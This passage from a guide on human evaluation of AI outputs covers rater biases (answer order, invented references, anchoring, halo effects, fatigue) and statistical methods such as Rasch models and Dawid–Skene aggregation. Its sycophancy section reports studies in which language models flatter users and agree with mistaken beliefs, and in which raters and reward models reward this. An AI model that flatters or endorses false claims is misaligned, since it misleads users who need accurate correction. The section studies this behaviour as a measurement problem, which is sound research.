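Having other raters judge the same pairs in reverse order would separate the effect of quality from the effect of order. Let q be the advantage that the originally second responses get from their quality, and b the advantage of appearing second. In the original order, their lead is q + b = 5.1 points. In the reverse order, the other responses get the advantage of appearing second, so the lead becomes q − b. If it is still 5.1 points, quality explains the entire original lead, whereas −5.1 would mean that order does. If it is 1.1, then q is 3.1 and b is 2.0. About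 1,200 pairs rated in each order would usually be enough to tell the two extremes apart.

The effect of answer order differs between studies, so researchers can't assume that it always favours the second answer. Wu and Aji showed every pair in both orders, and their experts favoured the second answer. Arena reported in May 2026 that voters favoured the answer on the left in comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It corrected for this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for style. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when positions were random. This is evidence against an order effect only if the researchers kept the order that raters saw. If they shuffled the responses afterwards, the figure would be close to half whether or not order affected the raters.

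The standard precaution is to randomise the order of the answers for each rater. If raters choose the second of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time, a model whose answers always come second would seem better. Randomising the order brings its win rate back to 50 per cent, but order still affects the individual votes that a reward model learns from. For important pairs, researchers can collect votes in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the preference reverses.

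How quickly answers appear can matter too. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, after controlling for length and layout. It suggests that users may associate a longer wait with deeper thinking, but says the slower answers could also have been better in some way it didn't measure. A study can rule out the effect of speed by waiting until both answers are complete before showing either, as BigCodeArena does with programs.

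### References and polished appearance

Raters seldom have time to open a reference, so an invented one could make a false answer more convincing by suggesting that somebody has checked the claim. Polished formatting may have a similar effect. LMSYS cites *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study of human and model judges, among work suggesting that people favour "pretty" and more detailed answers.

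A researcher can test whether references sway raters by adding them to one answer of a pair. Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, and 55 of another 100 choose A when it includes two invented references. A third group of 100 sees A with two real references that support its claims. If 55 of them also choose A, raters are probably rewarding references without checking them, but if 70 do, at least some raters can tell real references from invented ones. Groups this small have margins of error of about ten percentage points, so a real study would need several hundred raters in each group or many different pairs.

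The remedy is to check references before rating begins. A program can test whether each link works, and a person can confirm that the source supports the claim. Raters can then see the result beside each reference, or researchers can hide the references if they only want to measure clarity. Telling raters to check the sources themselves will achieve little if the time limit is too short.

### Searching for unsuspected biases

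All these tests require someone to suspect a particular feature first. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Findeis describes, works backwards from the choices to rules that could explain them. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which a model follows written principles when it judges outputs. The inverse method has five steps:

1. A language model sees each pair of answers with the rater's choice and suggests rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
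2. A program groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the researcher counts how often the rule picks the answer that the rater chose.
5. The researcher keeps the rules that apply often enough and predict the choices best.

Findeis tested whether the rules capture raters' preferences and not just the model's own by reversing all the human choices in a set of comparisons. Without rules, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With rules drawn from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed choices on pairs it hadn't seen, so the method had picked up preferences that the model didn't share.

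Findeis then generated 400 candidate rules, selected those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 human choices from three data sets. In this table, the first figure is how often the rule matched the rater's choice (50 per cent is chance), and the figure in brackets is the share of pairs the rule applied to.

| Rule (paraphrased): choose the answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
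|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) | 52% (80%) |
| uses a numbered list | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) | 73% (12%) |
| commits firmly to one position | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) | 59% (11%) |
| stays vague | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) | 30% (16%) |

Raters clearly disliked vague answers, which is hardly a bias. They preferred definitive answers in Chatbot Arena but not in PRISM, where many of the conversations were about controversial subjects. The AlpacaEval figure for definitive answers rests on only about 70 pairs and could be chance. The results also depend on how the rule is worded. When Findeis tested "makes more confident statements" instead, PRISM's raters favoured it, as Arena's voters had.

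A rule can predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. Answers with numbered lists, for example, may also be longer or better organised, and the language model that applies the rules may misjudge which answer is vague. Testing many rules also produces false discoveries. Of 400 rules unrelated to the choices, about 20 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore test the promising rules on new pairs, then change only the suspected feature in some outputs and see whether raters' choices change.

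## Reducing the effect of raters' beliefs, first impressions and fatigue

Some biases depend on who is rating and when. An argument for a four-day working week looks stronger to a rater who already wants one, and the same rater may judge it differently after three hours of rating. To find such biases, a researcher has to learn about the raters or change the rating session.

### Preference for agreement

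Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. One early explanation was that raters reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

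Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowd workers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake and explained it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters were judging somebody else's mistaken belief and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool raters, but not that they favour their own views. The paper also reports results for a reward model, which scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, and higher than an explained correction 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

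*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved from undeserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. A model judge scored how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points. Community Alignment is a data set with raters from five countries.

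| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The last row is worrying because Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong. But some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points. The more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

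Experiments can rule that out more easily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They rated the endorsing model's quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). In the other two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. They rated replies that took this person's side 0.64 and 0.90 points higher than replies that agreed with the Reddit verdict.

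Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, so people may have disliked disapproval more than they liked endorsement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful.

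In two studies, people did not rate a model more highly when it was made more flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The two versions told to flatter scored no higher than the ordinary one for satisfaction or trust. A version told to put accuracy before agreement scored lower than the ordinary one, by 0.64 points for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. They rated a more flattering chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03) than the ordinary one.

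Raters seem to penalise frankness more reliably than they reward extra flattery, perhaps because ordinary models already agree as much as people like. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time on tests where an even-handed model would do so 50 per cent of the time. Raters' bias against frankness could matter most in a study that compares an ordinary model with a franker one. However, Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have objected to the frank version's tone rather than to its disagreement.

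Researchers can test whether raters' beliefs bias their choices by asking for their opinions a few days before the study. Suppose answer A supports a four-day week and answer B opposes it. If 65 of 100 supporters choose A, and 45 of 100 opponents do, beliefs account for a gap of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. A panel split evenly between the two groups would choose A 55 per cent of the time, and a panel with 80 per cent supporters would choose it 61 per cent of the time. On factual questions, people with the correct belief may also know more, so researchers should compare each group's choices with ground truth.

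A balanced panel helps only when raters disagree. It doesn't help with personal quarrels, where nearly everyone wants to hear that they were right. Someone other than the person who asked could judge those answers, but all of Cheng and colleagues' participants took the user's role in the conversation, so their results can't show whether outsiders would be fairer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative pool of raters, and checking and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user should be corrected. These proposals come from their analysis and are untested.

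Asking raters a separate question about flattery may also help. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. This very large difference shows that people can recognise flattery when asked about it, but they may not think of it otherwise. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, participants considered flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Raters who recognise flattery may still not discount it, so a pilot should check whether the extra question changes the quality ratings.

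### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives, such as a suggested score. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested for it with 77 crowd workers, who rated replies from three early chatbots for readability and coherence using any numbers they liked. Some workers also saw a reference reply from the original Reddit conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities. Some rated both qualities on one screen, and others rated them on separate screens. These two differences produced four groups of 18 to 22 people each.

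| | Average rating | ICC, readability | ICC, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, no reference | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen, with reference | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, no reference | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens, with reference | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference moved ratings towards 100, and raters became more consistent in three of the four comparisons. That could be an improvement, since to give raters a common standard, exam trainers show them essays that have already been scored. But raters may have marked down good replies for differing from the reference. The experiment had no ground truth, so it couldn't measure whether accuracy rose or fell.

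An anchor can make ratings more consistent but less accurate if it draws all raters towards suggested scores unrelated to quality. The AI assistant in the earlier example had this effect when it led every rater to favour heavily commented code.

A researcher can measure how much suggested scores influence raters by adding a point to some suggestions at random and subtracting a point from the rest. This creates an average gap of two points between the two groups of suggestions. If raters then score the first group of outputs 0.6 points higher on average than the second, their ratings have shifted by 30 per cent of that gap. The simplest remedy is to record each rater's own score before showing them any suggestion or other people's ratings.

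The first output in a session can also act as an anchor. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order, but as with position on the screen, individual ratings are still affected. Separate screens might also weaken an anchor. In Santhanam and colleagues' study, the reference raised the average by 14 points on one screen and by 8 on separate screens, but the groups were too small to settle whether separating the screens helps.

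### The halo effect

Elangovan and colleagues say raters tend to take fluent text to be true because of the halo effect, and warn that this effect can bias factual judgements made on rating scales. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used such scales to judge whether AI-generated text was correct and complete.

Cheng and colleagues' live conversations may contain an example. People's trust in the model as a capable adviser was 0.43 points higher when it endorsed their conduct. Taking someone's side is poor evidence of ability, but people who sincerely believed they had been right may have seen it as good evidence. Hosking and colleagues' attention check provides a clearer example, since raters marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

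A high correlation between two criteria can come from the halo effect or from a real link between them. To separate the two, a researcher can compare the correlation when one rater scores both criteria with the correlation when different raters score them. Suppose accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.3. Each rater's overall impression of an output adds the same error to both scores, with a variance of 0.5, and random error adds another 0.5 to each score. The scores then correlate at (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.40 if one rater gives both, but at only 0.3/2 = 0.15 if different raters give them, and the difference is due to the halo effect.

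This comparison can't detect a halo effect that all raters share. If polished prose makes everyone think an answer is more accurate, ratings of prose and accuracy will correlate too strongly even when they come from different raters. Detecting a shared effect requires an experiment that improves the prose without changing the facts.

The same comparison suggests giving each criterion to different raters, or having one rater score all the outputs for accuracy before starting on clarity. Santhanam and colleagues' results suggest that separating criteria may lower agreement. Without a reference, the ICC for coherence was 0.76 when raters scored it beside readability and 0.15 when they scored it on its own screen. Raters may have been basing their coherence scores on readability, which was easier to judge, though a comparison of two groups of 18 can't establish that. For factual accuracy, Elangovan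 and colleagues recommend checking an answer claim by claim, but they do not test how much this reduces the halo effect.

### Expectations about the source

Raters' expectations can change their scores even when the text stays the same. In one of their scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, though AI had written all the replies. Participants rated the quality of replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher on the seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.99). That difference is as large as the advantage of flattering replies in the other scenario experiment.

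The AI label made people more sceptical of the reply but did not noticeably protect them from flattery. When the reply endorsed them, people became surer that they had been right whichever label they saw, with no significant difference between the labels. Telling raters that a machine wrote an answer is therefore not a dependable way to make them resist flattery.

A label such as "AI-generated" may lower all the scores without changing the ranking if it applies to every output. Labels matter when a study compares human answers with AI-generated ones, or when raters can see the names of models they have opinions about. A researcher can randomly assign labels to the same outputs to measure the effect, and afterwards tell raters about any false labels.

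To reduce the effect of raters' beliefs about the source, researchers usually hide it, but raters may still recognise a model from its style. Researchers can check for this by asking raters to guess the source after they finish rating. If raters are right 75 per cent of the time when chance is 50 per cent, they can often identify the source without seeing the names.

### Fatigue and mood

Fatigue may lead raters to skim answers, and distress may change what they want from them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences and that models then learn the shifted preferences. They suggest that highly validating, emotionally intense replies could be a sign of this. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for auditing models but reports no measured effect. They note that most public evidence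 of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who compare ordinary answers. The same workers may do both jobs, so strain from one could carry over to the other.

The statistical part of the argument is sound, because a lasting shift in raters' mood causes a systematic error, which more ratings can't remove. Suppose rested raters prefer a blunt, correct answer to a soothing one 60 per cent of the time, and exhausted raters do so 45 per cent of the time. Overall, raters prefer the blunt answer 52.5 per cent of the time if exhausted raters supply half of the ratings, but only 48 per cent of the time if they supply 80 per cent.

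Shared conditions also make a large panel less informative than it looks. If 100 raters all work under the same pressure, and their judgements of a pair correlate at 0.05 as a result, their average is only as precise as that of about 17 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data sets usually lack the information needed to check for this, such as time on task, breaks, workload and what raters had seen before. A project that runs its own study can record all of these. It should also randomise the order of outputs, so that difficult ones aren't concentrated at the end, and place gold items and repeated pairs throughout each session.

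The analyst can compare each rater's early and late work to look for fatigue. Detecting a fall in accuracy on gold items from 80 to 72 per cent takes about 440 judgements from each part of the session. Unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out fatigue, because practice may offset its effect. Comparing everyone who started with only those still working at the end would also mislead, since the most tired raters may have left.

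Total working time is a poor substitute for these checks. Santhanam and colleagues' raters took 57 minutes on average, and those who took longer mostly agreed less with each other. The slower raters may have been tired, but they may also have been interrupted or thought harder about each reply.

Shorter sessions, paid breaks and a gap between moderating disturbing content and comparing answers are sensible precautions, particularly given the working conditions described earlier. A project can test whether breaks improve its ratings by assigning them at random. If raters who stop for ten minutes after the first hour do better on later gold items than those who carry on, the breaks are worth paying for.

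## Separating rater error from output quality

Even well-trained, rested raters who can't see which model wrote an answer will give it different scores. Statistical methods can correct some rater errors, such as severity, the habit of giving lower scores than other raters would. But correction makes sense only for errors, and some disagreement reflects real differences of view.

### Error or difference of view

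Each output usually gets the label that most raters chose. This suits questions with one right answer, because careless mistakes tend to go in both directions and the majority outvotes them. It also produces the single label per output that most training methods need.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that the discarded labels contain information. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, the workers all chose "treats". They disagreed about a sentence that only hinted at this relation, by saying that people used DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply. A majority label would have hidden the difference between the clear sentence and the vague one. The distribution of labels settled at about 15 workers per sentence. Aroyo and Welty also found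 that more detailed guidelines raised agreement without raising quality, because the guidelines forced people into choices they didn't believe in.

Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative". This is hard to accept for many AI outputs, since a program that deletes the wrong file does so however many raters approve of it. Even Aroyo and Welty discard some labels. After setting aside the least clear sentences, they exclude workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and seldom agree with anyone else.

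Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested whether a classifier has to be trained on majority labels. They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had checked for hate speech, with about three raters per post. One classifier learned the majority label. Another learned to predict each rater's own labels, then took a majority vote of its predictions. The second matched the raters' majority slightly better, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed cases) of 59.5 against 57.3. It raised fewer false alarms but found only 60 per cent of the posts that the majority called hateful, compared with 69 per cent for the first classifier. On six emotions in Reddit comments, it did better on two and worse on four, though the two classifiers' score ranges overlapped. Keeping individual labels therefore did little harm to accuracy, even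 when measured against the majority label, and it allowed better predictions of which posts people would disagree about.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and likewise objected to treating disagreement as technical noise. Removing unusual raters can make the problem worse. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common filters for careless raters and found that the filters often removed people with minority opinions instead, because most careless raters labelled much like good ones.

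Both positions are right about some questions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, choose between them by how far a question depends on the person answering it. Applied to AI outputs, their three types of task look like this:

| What the question asks about | Example | What disagreement usually means | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something anyone can observe | Does the answer name a source? | Somebody made a mistake | The correct label |
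| A pattern that guidelines can define | Does the summary omit a main point? | Mistakes and some borderline cases | The majority label and the size of the majority |
| A judgement that draws on personal values or experience | Is the reply condescending? | Different views, with some mistakes | How opinions divide, and between whom |

Asking raters the same question again helps to separate mistakes from views in the last row. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call a reply condescending. If 36 of those 40 repeat that answer a week later, most of them hold a real view. If only 16 do, that is the result you would expect if every rater had a 40 per cent chance of saying yes each time.

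Researchers who know which groups their raters belong to can estimate mistakes and differences of view together. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) do this in *NUTMEG* by estimating a separate correct label for each group and a rate of careless answers for each rater. They simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items that each received five labels. Majority voting recovered the minority's view less accurately as the two groups disagreed about more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views, though it was less accurate for the minority. The simulation favoured the method because all careful raters in a group gave each item the same label, which real people won't do.

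### How many raters a study needs

When disagreement between raters is error, a study can average it out by using more raters. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate how many it needs. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) explains that a generalizability study estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, and a decision study uses those estimates to find a design that is reliable enough.

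Suppose that in a pilot every rater scores every output from 1 to 7, and the variance of the scores is 1.00. Differences between the outputs account for 0.30, and differences in the raters' severity for 0.15. The remaining 0.55 combines random slips with raters' different opinions about which outputs are better. (Separating those two would require raters to score some outputs twice.) If k raters score each output and the analyst averages their scores, both kinds of error shrink in proportion:

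absolute reliability = 0.30 / (0.30 + (0.15 + 0.55)/k)

When a study compares scores with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark of 5, the relevant reliability is 0.30 for one rater, 0.68 (0.30/0.44) for five and 0.81 (0.30/0.37) for ten.

If the study only has to rank the outputs and the same raters score all of them, severity doesn't matter and the 0.15 drops out of the formula:

| Raters per output | Scoring against a standard | Ranking outputs |
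|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The absolute-agreement form of the ICC applies to scoring outputs against a standard, and the consistency form applies to ranking them. Here, a reliability of 0.80 takes ten raters for scoring and eight for ranking. If different raters score different outputs, the lower absolute-agreement reliabilities apply to ranking too.

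The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used for over a century to predict how reliability grows with the length of a test, gives the same results. If R is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of k raters is:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.30, the formula gives a reliability of 1.5/2.2 = 0.68 for five raters and 3/3.7 = 0.81 for ten. Using R = 0.35 instead gives the values in the ranking column. The formula is useful when a paper reports only the reliability of a single rater, but it holds only if the additional raters are as reliable as the first and their errors are independent.

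A single rater's error variance of 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so one rater could easily give an output that deserves exactly 5 anything from about 3.4 to 6.6. The average of ten raters would usually fall within half a point of 5.

Asking the same rater again helps less than asking someone new, because it averages out only that rater's random errors. Kishore (2026) illustrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated scores from model judges. Running one judge five times raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.74 to 0.78, while running three different judges once each raised it to 0.87.

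A study that ranks models rather than single outputs usually gains more from extra prompts than from extra raters per prompt. Suppose the variance in scores is 0.05 between models, 0.25 from differences in how each model does across prompts, 0.02 from differences in how raters score each model, and 0.50 from the remaining error. The formula in *Reliability* divides each source of error by the number of prompts, raters or ratings that average it out. If ten raters all score each model's answers to the same 100 prompts, the reliability of the ranking is 0.91. If they instead split 1,000 prompts among themselves, so that each answer is scored once, the reliability is 0.95 with the same number of ratings. Several raters would still need to score some of the same prompts so that the study can compare them with one another.

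### The many-facet Rasch model

Averaging scores doesn't correct for harsh raters if they rate more of one AI model's outputs than another's. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for score-based rankings, so that an AI model doesn't rank higher just because its judge was lenient. The Rasch model also treats scores as ordered categories, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 6 to 7.

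Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version, where P(k) is the chance that a rater gives an output the score k on some criterion:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since high marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for clarity.
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
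- τ is the threshold between k − 1 and k, which shows how reluctant this rater is to take that particular step.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1.5, the difficulty of the criterion is 0.2, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the right-hand side is 0.8, so if the rater is choosing between a 5 and a 6, the chance of a 6 is 69 per cent. For a rater whose severity is 1, the right-hand side is −0.2 and the chance falls to 45 per cent. A program finds the values that make all the observed scores most probable, as it does for the Bradley–Terry model.

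A program can separate rater severity from output quality only if the raters score some of the same outputs. Suppose rater A scores only system X and gives it an average of 5.5, while rater B scores only system Y and gives it 4.5. Y may be worse or B may be harsher, and there is no way to calculate which from these scores. If both raters also score 30 of the same outputs, and B's scores are 0.8 points lower on average, B's severity explains 0.8 points of the 1-point gap and leaves 0.2. But 30 shared outputs are few, and if the differences between the two raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the remaining gap could be anything from about −0.2 to 0.6.

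Overlap can be indirect, so raters A and C needn't share any outputs if both share some with B. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with the raters mixed so that no group works only on its own outputs. A large project can instead give many raters a common set. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe a collection of 50,070 social media comments rated for hate speech by 11,143 people. Seventy of the comments have more than 200 ratings each, and the collection's creators built their measurement scale on those.

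The analyst can use the estimated values to find unusual raters. A rater with a high ρ is severe, and one with a low ρ is lenient. The thresholds show centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit gives a 1 only to a terrible output and a 7 only to a superb one, so the lowest threshold is very low, the highest is very high, and the standard deviation of the thresholds is large. One sentence in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's paper describes the spacing the other way round, but their results use this reading. They suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on each measure. This rule flags somebody even when the raters barely differ. In a panel of 15, it always picks out the most severe and the most lenient rater, so a flag justifies reviewing a rater's work but not dismissing the rater.

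Severity estimates can miss erratic raters, because someone who scores at random may have average severity. Fit statistics check for this by comparing a rater's actual scores with those the model predicts. A value near 1 is normal, and *Reliability* treats values above 1.3 as a sign of more noise than expected.

The thresholds can also expose a bad scale. In the hate speech collection, people didn't use the five possible answers to a question about genocide in a consistent order, so the answers were reduced to two. Agreement statistics don't always reveal this problem. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the original questions to nine language models, the models' answers about violence had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, although the thresholds between those answers were out of order.

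### Adjusting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI published from its 2020 research on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings of news summaries, scoring coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the researchers call policies. Seventeen were language models in various configurations, one was a set of human-written summaries, and one was the first three sentences of the article.

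At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. For those, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to the prevalence problem, since most raters gave many 7s. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5 per cent of the time but differed by more than a point 22.6 per cent of the time.

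Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stood out for avoiding the ends of the scale. The same rater's estimates varied from one policy to another, but many of them came from small samples.

By raw averages, T5 was the best language model, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained on human preferences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a statistical model that estimates quality from the scores but has no terms for raters, and the preference-trained model moved up to second place, just behind T5. When they added rater terms, this model and a smaller preference-trained one overtook T5, all the other language models and the human-written summaries. Models with no training in summarisation stayed near the bottom in all three rankings.

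### Whether the adjusted ranking is better

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresent how the models compare. They point out that the raters who scored the larger preference-trained model tended to be severe and to avoid the ends of the scale. They may be right, but the study's details allow other explanations.

Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would therefore have lowered every policy's average by a similar amount, so severity should have had little effect on the raw ranking. Part of the change also occurred when the simpler model replaced the raw averages, before any adjustment for raters.

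The larger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each policy, because a single model covering all 19 could not be estimated. Each model needs its own zero point, and the paper does not describe aligning them. If zero is the average severity of the raters who scored that policy, a policy with harsh raters would still look worse than it is. The paper calls its results a proof of concept and has no independent measure of quality for checking which ranking is more accurate.

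To test whether the adjustment improves the ranking, the researchers could recruit new raters, have all of them score the same fresh summaries from every policy, and see whether the raw or the adjusted ranking predicts the result better. For factual accuracy, they could check the summaries against the articles and count the false statements. Because these tests could show that the adjustment failed, they would provide better evidence than a changed ranking, which a faulty adjustment would also produce, or a closer fit to the ratings, which extra terms nearly always produce.

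*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a test of this kind on model judges that scored school essays. The researchers estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the essays and subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half. They then ranked the judges by their agreement with human raters, with and without the adjustment. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but none of the reversals was large enough to stand out from chance. The largest was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and the threshold was 0.107, so reporting only the number of swaps would have overstated the adjustment's importance.

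Adjusting for severity also doesn't make up for a lack of skill. The adjustment corrects for a rater who is two points too harsh, but not for one who prefers the wrong summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. The quality estimates from all eight people had a correlation of 0.41 with those from a panel of larger model judges. Using only the three experts raised the correlation to 0.69. The model judges aren't ground truth, so this doesn't prove that the experts were right, but it shows that the choice of raters still mattered a great deal after the adjustment.

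### Weighting votes by accuracy

Labels such as "A is better" or "faulty" cannot be averaged, so studies usually combine them by majority vote. If three independent raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time (all three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 per cent). If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 42.5 per cent of the time.

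A vote also gives every rater equal weight, regardless of accuracy. Suppose one rater who is right 80 per cent of the time prefers A, while three raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time prefer B. If their errors are independent, the first rating gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A, and the other three together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of B. A loses the vote three to one but has a 54 per cent probability of being the better output.

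The difficulty is finding out how accurate each rater is without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for errors in patients' medical records. A program using their method works in a loop:

1. It takes the majority label as a provisional answer for each output.
2. It compares each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake.
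3. It uses those error rates to calculate a new probability for each possible answer.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result includes a table of errors for each rater, which makes the method more flexible than a single weight. A rater who rejects too many programs, for instance, gives weak evidence with a rejection and strong evidence with an acceptance. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with abstract categories, which here become faulty and working programs. One program in five is faulty, and the raters have these habits:

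| | Calls a faulty program faulty | Calls a working program faulty | Verdict on this program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Faulty |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Faulty |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Working |

The probability that a program is faulty and receives these three ratings is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it works and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives an 11 per cent probability that the program is faulty, even though two of the three raters rejected it. The rarity of faulty programs explains only part of this. If half of all programs were faulty, the probability would still be only 34 per cent, because the first two raters often reject working programs and the third seldom misses a faulty one.

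The method gives no weight to a rater who answers at random, because those labels are equally likely whatever the truth. It can still use labels from a rater who is deliberately wrong. If a contractor picks the worse output nine times out of ten, reversing the contractor's choices gives the right answer nine times out of ten.

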